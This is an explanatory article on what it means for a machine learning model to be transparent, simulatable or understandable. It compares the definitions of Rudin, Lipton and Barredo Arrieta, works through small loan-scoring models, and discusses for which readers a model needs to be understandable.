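# Transparency, simulatability and understandability: judging whether a machine learning model can be understood, and by whom

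## What it means for a model to be transparent or a black box

In machine learning, a model is transparent if people can understand how it works from the model itself, and it is a black box if they cannot. The distinction matters most when a model's output affects a decision about someone's loan, medical treatment or bail, because the people affected and the people responsible for the decision may want to know how the model produced that output. Developers and researchers often describe their models as transparent or interpretable, but they do not all mean the same thing, so a claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

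### A model small enough to run by hand

A trained model consists of inputs, parameters and a calculation that turns them into an output. The inputs are facts about the case at hand, and the parameters are numbers fixed by training.

Take an invented example, a bank's model for small loans. Its inputs are the applicant's yearly income and the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year. Its calculation is a decision tree, which is a series of questions where each answer leads either to another question or to a result:

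1. Is the income at least 30,000? If not, refuse. If so, go to question 2.
2. Did the applicant miss more than one payment? If so, refuse. If not, approve.

The parameters are the two cut-offs, 30,000 and one. A training program would have picked both the questions and the cut-offs by searching past loan records for the splits that best separate borrowers who repaid from those who did not.

An applicant who earns 42,000 and missed two payments passes the first question and fails the second, so the output is a refusal. With one missed payment, the output would be an approval. Anyone who can compare two numbers can work out the output for any applicant in a few seconds, without a computer. The tree may still be bad (perhaps 30,000 is a poor cut-off), but a reader who can follow every step can at least object to it.

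### Too complicated, or secret

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. If a bank uses a decision tree with only two questions but keeps them secret, applicants cannot follow the model because it is proprietary. If the bank instead publishes a tree with forty thousand questions, they cannot follow it because it is too complicated. Some models are both proprietary and too complicated. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of arithmetic, tend to be too complicated.

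Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again after release. Its owner treats the formula as a trade secret. From its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand COMPAS if they could see the formula. For comparison, Rudin prints a complete model from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for males aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. COMPAS and the CORELS model had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

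Rudin is not entirely consistent about COMPAS. Elsewhere in the same paper, she uses the tool, which takes more than 130 factors as input, as an example of an overly complicated model in which clerks' typing errors can change a bail decision. Two careful people could disagree about whether a formula with 130 inputs is too complicated, so that judgement needs some measure of complexity to support it.

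If a complicated model is public, an outside analyst knows its variables and form and can study its parts, but the analyst may not even be able to run test cases on a simple model that is secret. Secrecy can also give a model's owner a reason to make it more complicated, because rivals can easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, as Rudin points out.

Publishing a model's parameters ends their secrecy but does not by itself make the model understandable. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced a large language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, described in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Later that month it put the parameters online for anyone to download, as the news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026). A person reading one parameter every second, without sleeping, would need almost 89,000 years to read them all, and would still not have begun to calculate the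 model's output. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI governance, makes the general point that full access to a model's parameters may still not reveal what led to a particular output.

European law also treats disclosing an algorithm and making it understandable to the person affected as separate problems. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that communicating an algorithm does not give such a person a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The company has to describe the procedure so that the customer can understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. If the company claims that the information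 contains trade secrets, it must show the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

A model can be secret in some respects and open in others. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) distinguishes whether outsiders can query the model, whether its developers have released the parameters and code, whether they have described the training, and whether someone else could retrain it. None of these determines whether anyone can follow the model's calculation.

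Rudin's division leaves out the reader's technical illiteracy as a source of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses the division alongside an older list by Burrell, which includes technical illiteracy as well as scale and complexity, and corporate or state secrecy. If the bank published its two-question tree only as computer code, the tree would be a black box to any applicant who cannot read code, though it is neither complicated nor secret.

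Researchers now disagree about how well the "too complicated" label fits neural networks. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that the networks' apparent opacity comes largely from bad tools and a failure of imagination. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an early language model in 2023, but now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that understanding single neurons can guarantee a complete picture, since neurons work in combination. Even if Cammarata is right, people understand the parts better but still could not work through the whole model by hand.

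### How a model works, and what else it can tell people

The standard vocabulary for model transparency comes largely from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton informally defines transparency as the opposite of opacity or "blackbox-ness", and says it suggests some understanding of the model's mechanism. Lipton separates transparency ("how does the model work?") from post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"), in which a separate method produces an account of the model's outputs after training.

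A post-hoc explanation can be a generated sentence of justification, an image with the parts that most affected the output coloured in, or a list of past cases that resemble the present one. Such explanations are attractive because a developer can add them to an opaque model without reducing its accuracy. Lipton observes that people are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can inspect the process in the doctor's brain that led to it, and the reasons may come from a different process.

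A post-hoc explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. Suppose an outsider who sees only the results of the bank's tree fits a second model to them, and finds that the rule "refuse applicants under 25, approve the rest" reproduces nine results in ten. The rule matches these results because young applicants tend to earn less, but the tree doesn't use age.

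Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that used race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that never uses race could produce the same pattern. Rudin also argues that any explanation of this kind must be wrong somewhere, because if it agreed completely with the original model, it would be that model, and nobody would need the original.

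This seems right for explanations that work as replacement models, but it is less convincing against narrower statements. "With one fewer missed payment, you would have been approved" is exactly true of the applicant who earns 42,000, although it leaves most of the tree undescribed, and the Court of Justice suggested roughly this sort of information as one suitable way to inform a customer. Rudin instead objects to such statements because several changes might each reverse the decision, and the easiest one depends on the applicant's circumstances, which the company usually does not know.

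Lipton concedes that the division is not absolute, since some methods that analysts apply after training try to work out what the parameters do. Someone checking a claim still needs to settle first which side of the division it falls on. If a company says its model is transparent and then produces a tool that explains individual outputs, the tool is evidence for a different claim.

### Why the words needed sorting out

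Lipton examined the term "interpretable" because researchers kept applying it to their models without saying what it meant. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific. The literature suggested the second. Researchers wanted interpretable models for different reasons, such as trusting them, finding causes or checking them for fairness, and the properties they said made a model interpretable varied just as much.

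A linear model, which adds up its weighted inputs, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network when the linear model has enough inputs. Lipton therefore rejected the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not, and argued that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first give a specific definition of the term.

Three years later Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 contributions to the field and tried to give each word its own meaning. They also define comprehensibility, which concerns whether a learning algorithm can express what it has learned in a form people understand. The other four definitions are these:

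| Term | Definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Where it overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The ability to explain, or to give the meaning, in terms a human can understand | They also describe it as a passive characteristic of a model and equate it with transparency |
| Explainability | An active characteristic: what a model does to clarify its internal functions, through an interface that is both accurate and comprehensible | Explaining is already part of the definition of interpretability |
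| Transparency | The model is understandable by itself | It depends wholly on what "understandable" means |
| Understandability | A human understands the model's function without needing an explanation of its internal structure | They also use it for how well a human can understand a single decision |

The last two rows cause the most difficulty. For Lipton, transparency concerns the model's mechanism. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, and their notion of understanding does not require any account of the model's internal structure. Taken literally, a model could therefore count as transparent without anyone having looked inside it. They probably do not intend this, since they adopt Lipton's account of transparency and its levels almost unchanged. Still, a claim that a model is transparent remains ambiguous if it only quotes their definition.

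Usage has not settled since then. Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, say that explainability concerns a model's internal logic, while interpretability is more about how inputs relate to outputs. Many others use the terms the other way round. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study with fifteen people from industry and academia, ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its internals, and seven thought the two words were interchangeable. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent. Rudin doubts that there can be a single definition of interpretability, because what makes a model understandable differs between domains.

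An assessor does not need everyone to agree on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. Both words mean very little until they are defined, so it is safer to ask whether a claim is about how the model itself works or about an explanation produced afterwards.

In Lipton's strictest sense, a transparent model is simulatable, meaning that a person can work out the output from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. Lipton's looser senses concern the model's parts and its training procedure. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call understandability "a two-sided matter". It depends on features of the model, such as small size and meaningful inputs, and on the reader's knowledge, time and purpose. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) includes the reader in its definition of a black box, under which the same model can be opaque in different ways to its developers, subject experts and ordinary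 users.

Anyone who makes or checks a claim of transparency therefore has five questions to answer. Their order matters because each answer narrows the next question.

1. Which sense of transparency does the claim use? The bank's tree is transparent as a whole. A much larger tree might be transparent only in its parts.
2. For whom? A loan officer, an applicant and an auditor bring different knowledge to the same two questions.
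3. How much work does the model demand of that reader? Two comparisons take seconds, and a formula with 130 inputs takes a good deal longer.
4. How has anyone tested it? A developer's opinion that people can follow a model is weaker evidence than a trial in which they did.
5. What is the understanding useful for? An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs something different from an auditor who is looking for a bad cut-off.

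## Deciding which level of transparency is being claimed

Lipton calls transparency of the whole model simulatability, transparency of its parts decomposability, and transparency of the training procedure algorithmic transparency. A model can be transparent at one of these levels but not at another.

### The whole model, its parts and its training

A model is simulatable if a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time, as with the bank's two-question tree. A linear model with 5,000 inputs is not, because each prediction requires 5,000 multiplications, which alone would take almost 14 hours at ten seconds each. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that people could disagree about it by only several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a minute and a week are about four orders of magnitude apart. A developer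 who claims simulatability should therefore say how long one prediction takes by hand.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. A question in a medical decision tree meets this requirement if it picks out, for example, all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A weight in a linear model does so if it describes how strongly one input is associated with the outcome. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs are not decomposable. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) describes a popular dataset of 284,807 European card transactions for training fraud detectors, in which 28 of the 30 inputs are principal components called V1 to V28. Each component is a weighted mixture of the original variables, whose names the publishers withheld for privacy. If a linear model trained on this data gave V14 a weight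 of −0.8, no outsider could say what that means about a transaction.

Even when a model's inputs have names, the meaning of a weight depends on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, vaccination may be associated with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads the vaccination weight alone could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

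Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is about the learning algorithm and not about the model that comes out of it. The test is whether someone can prove in advance what training will do, even on data that nobody has collected yet. Linear regression passes. Take a model that predicts y as w times x, where w is its only parameter, and two training cases: x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 3. Training looks for the w with the smallest squared error:

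(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² = 5w² − 16w + 13

The graph of this error is an upward-opening parabola with one lowest point, at w = 1.6, so a sound training program will end there wherever it starts. With more parameters, the parabola becomes a bowl in more dimensions, which still has a single lowest point as long as no input is an exact combination of the others. A proof that training will reach this point gives some confidence in a system that retrains itself automatically on new data. Deep networks lack such a proof because their error surfaces are far more irregular. Developers search these surfaces with methods that work well in practice but aren't guaranteed to work on a new problem.

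### Why no type of model is transparent in itself

In Lipton's strictest sense, a model is transparent only if it is simulatable, meaning that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Whether a model of any type meets this standard therefore depends on its size, and Lipton has the same doubts about rule-based systems and decision trees as about linear models.

A neural network that makes the bank's loan decisions could be small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are the applicant's income in tens of thousands and the number of missed payments. One unit subtracts 3 from the income, another subtracts 1 from the missed payments, and both replace a negative result with zero. The network multiplies the payment unit's result by five, subtracts that from the income unit's result, and approves the loan if the final result is above zero. For the applicant who earns 42,000 and missed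 two payments, the units give 1.2 and 1, so the final result is 1.2 − 5 = −3.8 and the network rejects the loan. With one missed payment, the final result is 1.2 and the network approves it. Anyone can do this calculation on paper in a minute, and can also work out that an income above 80,000 outweighs two missed payments.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree that a model's size can matter more than its type. They count a neural network with a single unit as simulatable, but not a rule-based system with too many rules, even if each rule is simple.

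The strict sense is hard to apply to trees, because a tree can be enormous while each prediction uses very little of it. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million end points, yet each applicant answers at most 20 of the questions. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the calculation needed for a single prediction. An applicant can check a refusal by following those 20 questions, but an auditor looking for a bad cut-off would have to read the whole tree, which is too large for a person to do.

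Some theoretical results rank whole types of model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call one class of models more interpretable than another if certain questions about its outputs are computationally easier to answer. Under that definition and the standard assumptions of complexity theory, they prove that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks.

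Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, applied the same approach to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. One question they studied is how few inputs would have to change to reverse a prediction. For a single tree, the time a computer needs to answer this grows only moderately with the tree's size. For an ensemble of trees the problem is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known method grows extremely fast in the worst case. Several such questions become tractable again if the ensemble has only a few trees, but they are already hard for an ensemble of just two linear models.

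These proofs are compatible with Lipton's view, because they describe how a computer's work grows as the models in a class get larger, while Lipton asks whether a person can work through one particular model. A pair of linear models with three inputs each belongs to a hard class, but anyone can still run it by hand. Likewise, saying that a model is a decision tree may support a comparison between classes of model, but it doesn't show that the particular tree is simulatable.

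### Whether a simulatable model passes at the other levels too

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that Lipton's levels are nested, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. If they are right, one successful test by hand would establish all three. Lipton does not claim this, and he describes a trade-off between two of the levels. A linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of a deep network, which makes it less decomposable even though it is still algorithmically transparent.

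The nesting is plausible for a decision tree as it grows. In Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' account, a small tree with understandable inputs is simulatable. Once the tree is too large to simulate, people can still understand its parts. As it grows further and its inputs become more complex, only algorithmic transparency remains.

This order breaks down when a small model has meaningless inputs. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Credit Approval* data set holds 690 credit card applications with 15 inputs each, and to protect confidentiality it has meaningless symbols in place of all the original names and values. An invented tree for data of this kind might be:

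1. Is A9 equal to "t"? If not, refuse. If so, go to question 2.
2. Is A11 greater than 2? If not, refuse. If so, approve.

The tree outputs an approval for an applicant with A9 equal to "t" and A11 equal to 6. A reader can work this out in seconds, so the tree is simulatable. But it isn't decomposable, because the reader can't say why either question is relevant to credit, and wouldn't notice if A9 stood for the applicant's sex. The card company presumably knows what the symbols stand for and could explain both questions. With the fraud data, even a key to the symbols might not help much, since V14 would still be a mixture of many variables.

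A model can also be simulatable and decomposable without being algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense. Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*, explicitly require the first two properties of their model and not the third. An ordinary tree can ask about only one position in a DNA sequence at a time, so it has to grow deep to recognise even a short pattern such as TATA. Their method, DEFT, builds each question in several steps:

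1. A large language model proposes features of the sequence, each with a name, a reason and a precise description.
2. The language model writes code that calculates each feature.
3. The program scores how well each feature separates the training cases.
4. The language model sees the scores and proposes better features, for 20 rounds, after which the program keeps the best one.

One of the resulting features is the percentage of the base G in a stretch of 30 positions, which a biologist can count. In predicting where an enzyme that transcribes DNA will pause, DEFT reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for ordinary trees and 86.8% for a convolutional neural network. But Huynh and colleagues have not proved that the search for features converges, and they leave this for future work.

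Their experiments also show that a shallow tree isn't necessarily easy to simulate. Some of DEFT's features, such as the stacking energy of base pairs over 40 positions, would be tedious to calculate by hand. When Huynh and colleagues dropped the instruction to keep features simple and intuitive, the accuracy of a tree with a single question rose from 76.2% to 81.0%, but the features became more complex, so answering that question would take more work.

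A more basic objection to the nesting is that algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is a property of the procedure that produces a model, so inspecting the finished model cannot establish it. For example, two banks could use the same two-question tree. Bank A found it with a program that checks every possible two-question tree against past loans and keeps the most accurate, with a fixed rule for ties. Bank B got it from a language model. The tree is equally simulatable and decomposable at both banks, but only Bank A can prove what its procedure will produce from next year's records.

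The nesting would hold under three extra assumptions. First, simulating a model would have to include understanding what each input and step means, so following rules blindly would not count. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues may intend this, since they want a person to be able to reason about the model as a whole. Second, understanding the parts would have to include understanding how they combine. Third, algorithmic transparency would have to be about how the model gets from an input to an output, so anyone who could run the model by hand would have shown that it is algorithmically transparent.

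### One name for training and for prediction

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand the process by which a model produces an output from its input. They then restate this using Lipton's example of the linear model's error surface, which is about training. Understanding how a model produces an output is separate from understanding how it is trained. For example, Bank B can follow its tree from any input to the output without being able to predict what tree training will produce next year.

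Later papers define algorithmic transparency differently. Mohammadkhani and colleagues keep to Lipton's sense and call a model algorithmically transparent if people can investigate its training mathematically. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) also ties the term to the learning algorithm. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper on hand gesture recognition, repeats a definition that covers how either the parameters or the predictions are produced, so a developer could satisfy it with evidence about only one.

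Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, apply both standards in one paragraph. They consider the nearest-neighbours method, which classifies a new case by finding the most similar stored cases, transparent because its procedure for producing an output is clear. But they don't consider neural networks transparent, because the function that training minimises is elusive and training only approximates a solution. If they had judged networks by how they produce an output, as they did nearest neighbours, they would have found a long but completely specified series of arithmetic steps.

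Inconsistent numbering of the levels adds to the confusion. Belle and Papantonis call simulatability the first level and algorithmic transparency the third. Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022), in *Greybox XAI*, use the opposite order, from least transparent (algorithmic transparency) to most (simulatability), although four of the five researchers also worked on the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) lists simulatability first and then states that each level includes the characteristics of the preceding one. Taken literally, this would reverse the nesting and make every algorithmically transparent model simulatable, including a linear model with 5,000 inputs.

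A buyer comparing two products that both advertise "first-level transparency" could easily be misled, because one supplier may mean that a person can run the whole model by hand, and the other only that the general procedure is understandable. Bennetot and colleagues hold that six types of model, including decision trees and linear regression, are always algorithmically transparent. On that view, a tree with forty thousand questions has one degree of transparency just by being a tree, though it has none in Lipton's strictest sense. The buyer should ignore the level numbers and ask each supplier which test the model passed.

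### Common models at each level

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also assess types of model against each level, in a table that is easy to misread. For linear regression, the entry under decomposability describes a model with too many inputs and interactions to simulate, and the entry under algorithmic transparency describes one too complex to analyse without mathematical tools. These entries describe how the model becomes less transparent as it grows, not the conditions it must meet to reach each level. In their own table, Belle and Papantonis shorten the decomposability entry to "Too many interactions and predictors", which looks like a reason for failing that level. In both tables, tree ensembles and multi-layer networks meet none of the levels, whatever their size.

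The table below gives conditions for passing Lipton's tests. Here, algorithmic transparency refers to the training algorithm. The table's account of what a person has to work through largely follows *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022), which counts all the trees in a random forest and the whole training set for nearest neighbours. An additive model adds up one curve per input, and a random forest takes a vote among trees that a program has trained on random samples of the data.

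| Model | Simulatable if | Decomposable if | Algorithmically transparent if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | There are few enough inputs to add up by hand | Each input has a plain meaning, and the reader knows that each weight depends on the other inputs | No input is an exact combination of the others; training then has one solution |
| Logistic regression | As for linear regression, with a further step to turn the sum into a probability | As for linear regression, but the weights act on log-odds | As for linear regression, and the classes overlap or training penalises large weights |
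| Decision tree | The path is short (for one prediction) or the whole tree is small (for the strict sense) | Every question uses a meaningful input | The program searches exhaustively or proves its tree optimal; a step-by-step program passes only in part |
| Rule list | The rules are few and short | Every condition has a meaning, and the reader takes into account that a rule applies only when all earlier ones fail | As for decision trees |
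| Nearest neighbours | There are few stored cases and few inputs to compare | The inputs and the measure of similarity both have a plain meaning | Passes almost trivially, since training only stores the cases |
| Additive model | There are few curves, and a person can read values off them | Each curve belongs to one meaningful input, or to a pair | The method of fitting the curves has a provable solution |
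| Random forest | There are only a few small trees, since the reader must run them all and count the votes | Every question uses a meaningful input, and the reader can follow the vote | Passes at most in part, since the procedure is simple to state but its random samples change the trees |
| Deep network | Fails at any usual size | Inputs and inner units all have a meaning, which is rare and hard to show | Fails, since no general proof says what training will find |

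Trees and rule lists are the hardest to place in the last column. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that training becomes NP-hard when the objective includes the model's complexity, such as the number of inputs it uses. Most programs therefore build a tree greedily, choosing the best next question without checking whether one that looks worse now would lead to a better tree later. Anyone can follow the steps of such a program, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best tree. A developer who insists on a small model for the sake of simulatability may therefore make the training problem harder to solve and analyse.

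### How a 2026 benchmark uses the levels

In January 2026 a large comparison of interpretable models put the scheme to practical use. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for yes-or-no classification on 216 data sets. They gave each method a single label for its primary kind of transparency:

- **Simulatability:** decision trees, optimal sparse decision trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula.
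- **Decomposability:** linear and logistic regression with several variants, and two kinds of additive model.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, which combines probabilities for the separate inputs as if they were independent.

Linear regression is Lipton's example of algorithmic transparency, but it does not carry that label. Billa and colleagues define the term by whether the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. A reader with Lipton's sense in mind would also miss the optimal sparse trees. Their training program can prove that it has found the best tree, though it may take up to a hundred times as long as an ordinary training program.

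Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels of questions to keep them simulatable, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A six-level tree can still have 63 questions and 64 end points. One prediction needs at most six questions, so it is easy to work out by hand, but few people could hold the whole tree in mind. The search for formulas allowed formulas with up to 70 elements, including logarithms and sines, but the ones it selected were short.

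Billa and colleagues compared the sizes of models within each family, counting non-zero weights for linear models and nodes for trees. They did not try to measure interpretability itself because it has no accepted measure. They labelled methods rather than trained models, so polynomial regression also counts as decomposable, although it multiplies inputs together and, they say, loses transparency because of its number of terms. When selecting data sets, they removed synthetic ones and those with too many missing values, but did not check whether the inputs meant anything to a reader. Under their scheme, a logistic regression trained on V1 to V28 of the fraud data would count as decomposable.

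## Saying for whom the model should be understandable

Whether an input has a plain meaning depends on who is reading the model, as with the coded columns of the credit card data. Working through even a small model by hand takes some arithmetic, time and motivation. A developer who calls a model understandable therefore has to say who is supposed to understand it and what they will use that understanding for.

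### What the model offers and what the reader brings

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide understandability into model understandability and human understandability. Model understandability covers properties that are the same for every reader, such as the model's size and the meaning of its inputs. Human understandability covers the reader's cognitive skills and goals. If a bank gives its staff half a day of training, more of them can understand its model even though the model is no simpler.

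They include the audience in their definition of explainability for the same reason. Which details are worth giving, and whether they make anything clear, depends on who receives them. They also think it is harder to measure objectively whether someone has understood a model than to measure the model itself, for example by counting its parameters. This may be why developers so often report a model's size without saying who is meant to understand it.

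Their example is logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. In their view it clearly meets all three levels of transparency, which is fair for a small model, but it may still need post-hoc explanation, mainly visualisation, when the audience is not expert. Needing a chart does not make the model a black box. A chart drawn directly from the model's formula can be exactly right, unlike a second model fitted to the outputs.

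### One scoring model, four readers

Suppose the bank replaces its two-question tree with a small logistic regression. The model first calculates a score:

score = 0.5 × income in tens of thousands − 1 × missed payments + 0.2 × years at current address − 0.5

It then converts the score into an estimated probability that the applicant will repay the loan:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The bank approves the loan if the probability is at least 70%, which corresponds to a score of about 0.85. If the applicant who earns 42,000 and missed two payments has lived at the same address for two years, the score is 2.1 − 2 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0, the probability is 50%, and the bank refuses. With one missed payment, the score would be 1 and the probability 73%, so the bank would approve.

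| Reader | Can compute | Needs to know | Likely to go wrong in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Any score and probability, and how training arrived at the weights | What the branches record as a missed payment | Noticing that a record is wrong |
| Loan officer | Any score and probability, with a calculator | The cut-off, and how a change in the score affects the probability | Saying how much one missed payment matters |
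| Auditor | Any decision, and how much of one input makes up for another | Who the past applicants were, and which rules the bank must follow | Looking for unfair effects in the formula alone |
| Applicant | Their own score, if the bank supplies the formula and the data | Which data the bank used, and what would have reversed the refusal | Judging whether the weights are reasonable |

The loan officer's difficulty comes from the step that turns the score into a probability of repayment. If this applicant had missed no payments, the probability would be 88%. The first missed payment lowers it by 15 percentage points and the second by another 23. An officer who sees the weight of −1 and tells customers that every missed payment lowers the probability by 15 points is wrong about the second one. Each missed payment divides the odds of repayment by the same factor, about 2.7. A chart of the probability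 against the number of missed payments would prevent the mistake without anyone needing to learn about odds.

The auditor can work out that five more years at the same address make up for one missed payment. Someone who has just moved therefore needs a cleaner record than a neighbour with the same income. This might put recent immigrants at a disadvantage, but the auditor cannot tell from the formula alone, without knowing who applied and how long they had lived at their addresses.

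The developer sees only the number 2 in the column for missed payments. A branch may have recorded one of those payments as missed because it arrived a day late. The applicant may not know what a logarithm is, but is the person most likely to notice the error.

All of these readers could run the model with a pocket calculator, so it is simulatable for each of them. But being able to run it does not give the officer a correct sense of the weights or the auditor any information about past applicants.

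### Describing an audience

One way to describe an audience is by its role. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles that people, or in future perhaps machines, can have in relation to a machine learning system. In their loan example, the roles look like this:

- **Creators** own or build the system. They may be the lender's own staff or an outside supplier.
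- **Operators** enter the data and receive the output, so they are the staff who deal with customers.
- **Executors** make the decisions. Tomsett and colleagues give this role to senior employees who set the lending rules, because the staff at the counter only pass on the result.
- **Decision-subjects** are the loan applicants.
- **Data-subjects** are the people whose records the lender used for training, such as past applicants.
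- **Examiners** audit or investigate the system, for example on behalf of a regulator or an ombudsman.

A list like this helps a developer notice people they would otherwise forget. Data-subjects, for example, may never see an output, but they may want to know what would happen if they had their records deleted. Deleting a record changes a nearest-neighbours model immediately, because the model uses the stored cases directly, whereas a neural network stays the same until someone retrains it.

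People in different roles also need different information. Tomsett and colleagues think that creators need explanations of the system's outputs and transparency about how it works, whereas an executor who does not operate the system will probably gain little from transparency. Some of the readers' goals conflict. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender may worry that applicants who understand the model too well will game it.

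But you can't infer much about what a person knows from their role. The applicant might be a retired statistician, and an auditor could be an accountant, a lawyer or a data scientist. Roles also overlap. Someone who plans a drive with a phone app is its operator, executor and decision-subject at once. Tomsett and colleagues discussed, but did not settle, whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when the two discuss a system's recommendation.

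Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that such categories mix up what people know with what they need. Model "consumers", for instance, include both doctors and patients, who are likely to need different explanations because their medical knowledge differs. An auditor may want as much detail as a developer without having a developer's training. People's needs can also change as they get used to a model, even if their role stays the same.

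The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues matches each goal of explanation with its main audiences. For fairness, it lists regulators and the people affected by decisions but omits developers, who are often in the best position to find and remove an unfair effect before anyone uses the model. Suresh and colleagues point out that almost everyone involved with a model is likely to want some idea of how biased it is.

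They also reject the single scale from novice to expert. Instead, they distinguish three types of knowledge:

- **Formal** knowledge is the theory that people learn from textbooks and long education.
- **Instrumental** knowledge is the ability to apply theory with tools, which people learn by demonstration and practice.
- **Personal** knowledge comes from a person's own experience and values, and is hard to write down.

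Each of the three types of knowledge can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider physical and social setting, which makes nine combinations. The bank's developer has formal knowledge of machine learning, the loan officer has instrumental knowledge of lending, and the applicant has personal knowledge of their own payments. The applicant would probably come last on a scale of machine learning expertise, but nobody is better placed to say whether the second payment was missed.

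The other half of the framework divides people's needs into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. The applicant's goal might be fair treatment by lenders, the objective to overturn this refusal, and the task to check the number of missed payments. A journalist with no loan application could have the same task. Suresh and colleagues applied their vocabulary to 58 papers about interpretability systems or their users, and found that it could consistently describe the people and needs in them.

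Some evidence for separating kinds of knowledge comes from medicine. Suresh and colleagues cite research by Cai and colleagues in which medical practitioners asked for an "AI primer". On a single scale of knowledge, they would have counted as novices. But their training and their work with other clinical technology had taught them that a model's output would be imperfect, and they could think of cases on which to test an AI assistant. A developer who treated them as beginners would have explained things they knew and missed the test cases they could offer.

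Simplifying explanations for a vague "layperson" has not worked well either. Suresh and colleagues point to experiments in which methods with simpler visuals often failed to be useful in practice. They also cite research by Bhatt and colleagues on organisations that wanted to give users insight into their models. In many of these organisations, only the developers ended up using the explanation methods.

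Filling in nine combinations of knowledge and three levels of need for every reader is a lot of work, and a role may be enough when the question is who has access to a model. A claim of understandability should specify at least the reader's knowledge and task, and also how much time the reader has, which neither scheme includes. For example, "understandable to loan staff" is too vague to test, but a researcher could recruit ten loan officers to test whether a model is "understandable to a loan officer with a year's experience and no training in statistics, who has five minutes to tell a customer why the bank refused".

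### Whether interpretability belongs to the model

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability is a property of the model alone or of a model and a reader together. The complexity proofs by Barceló, Monet and colleagues, for example, involve no human reader. Leaving the reader out avoids some practical problems. If interpretability depends on the reader, the bank's model could become more interpretable when the bank hires a statistician, even though its weights stay the same. A supplier could also blame any failure on the customer's staff.

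Tomsett and colleagues take the opposite view, and say that the question should be to whom a system is interpretable. They define transparency as how much information a system provides about its workings and training data, and interpretability as how much of that information, and of any explanations, a reader takes in and can use. The loan officer's mistake supports their view, because a statistician would not have made it and nobody could have predicted it by counting the model's inputs.

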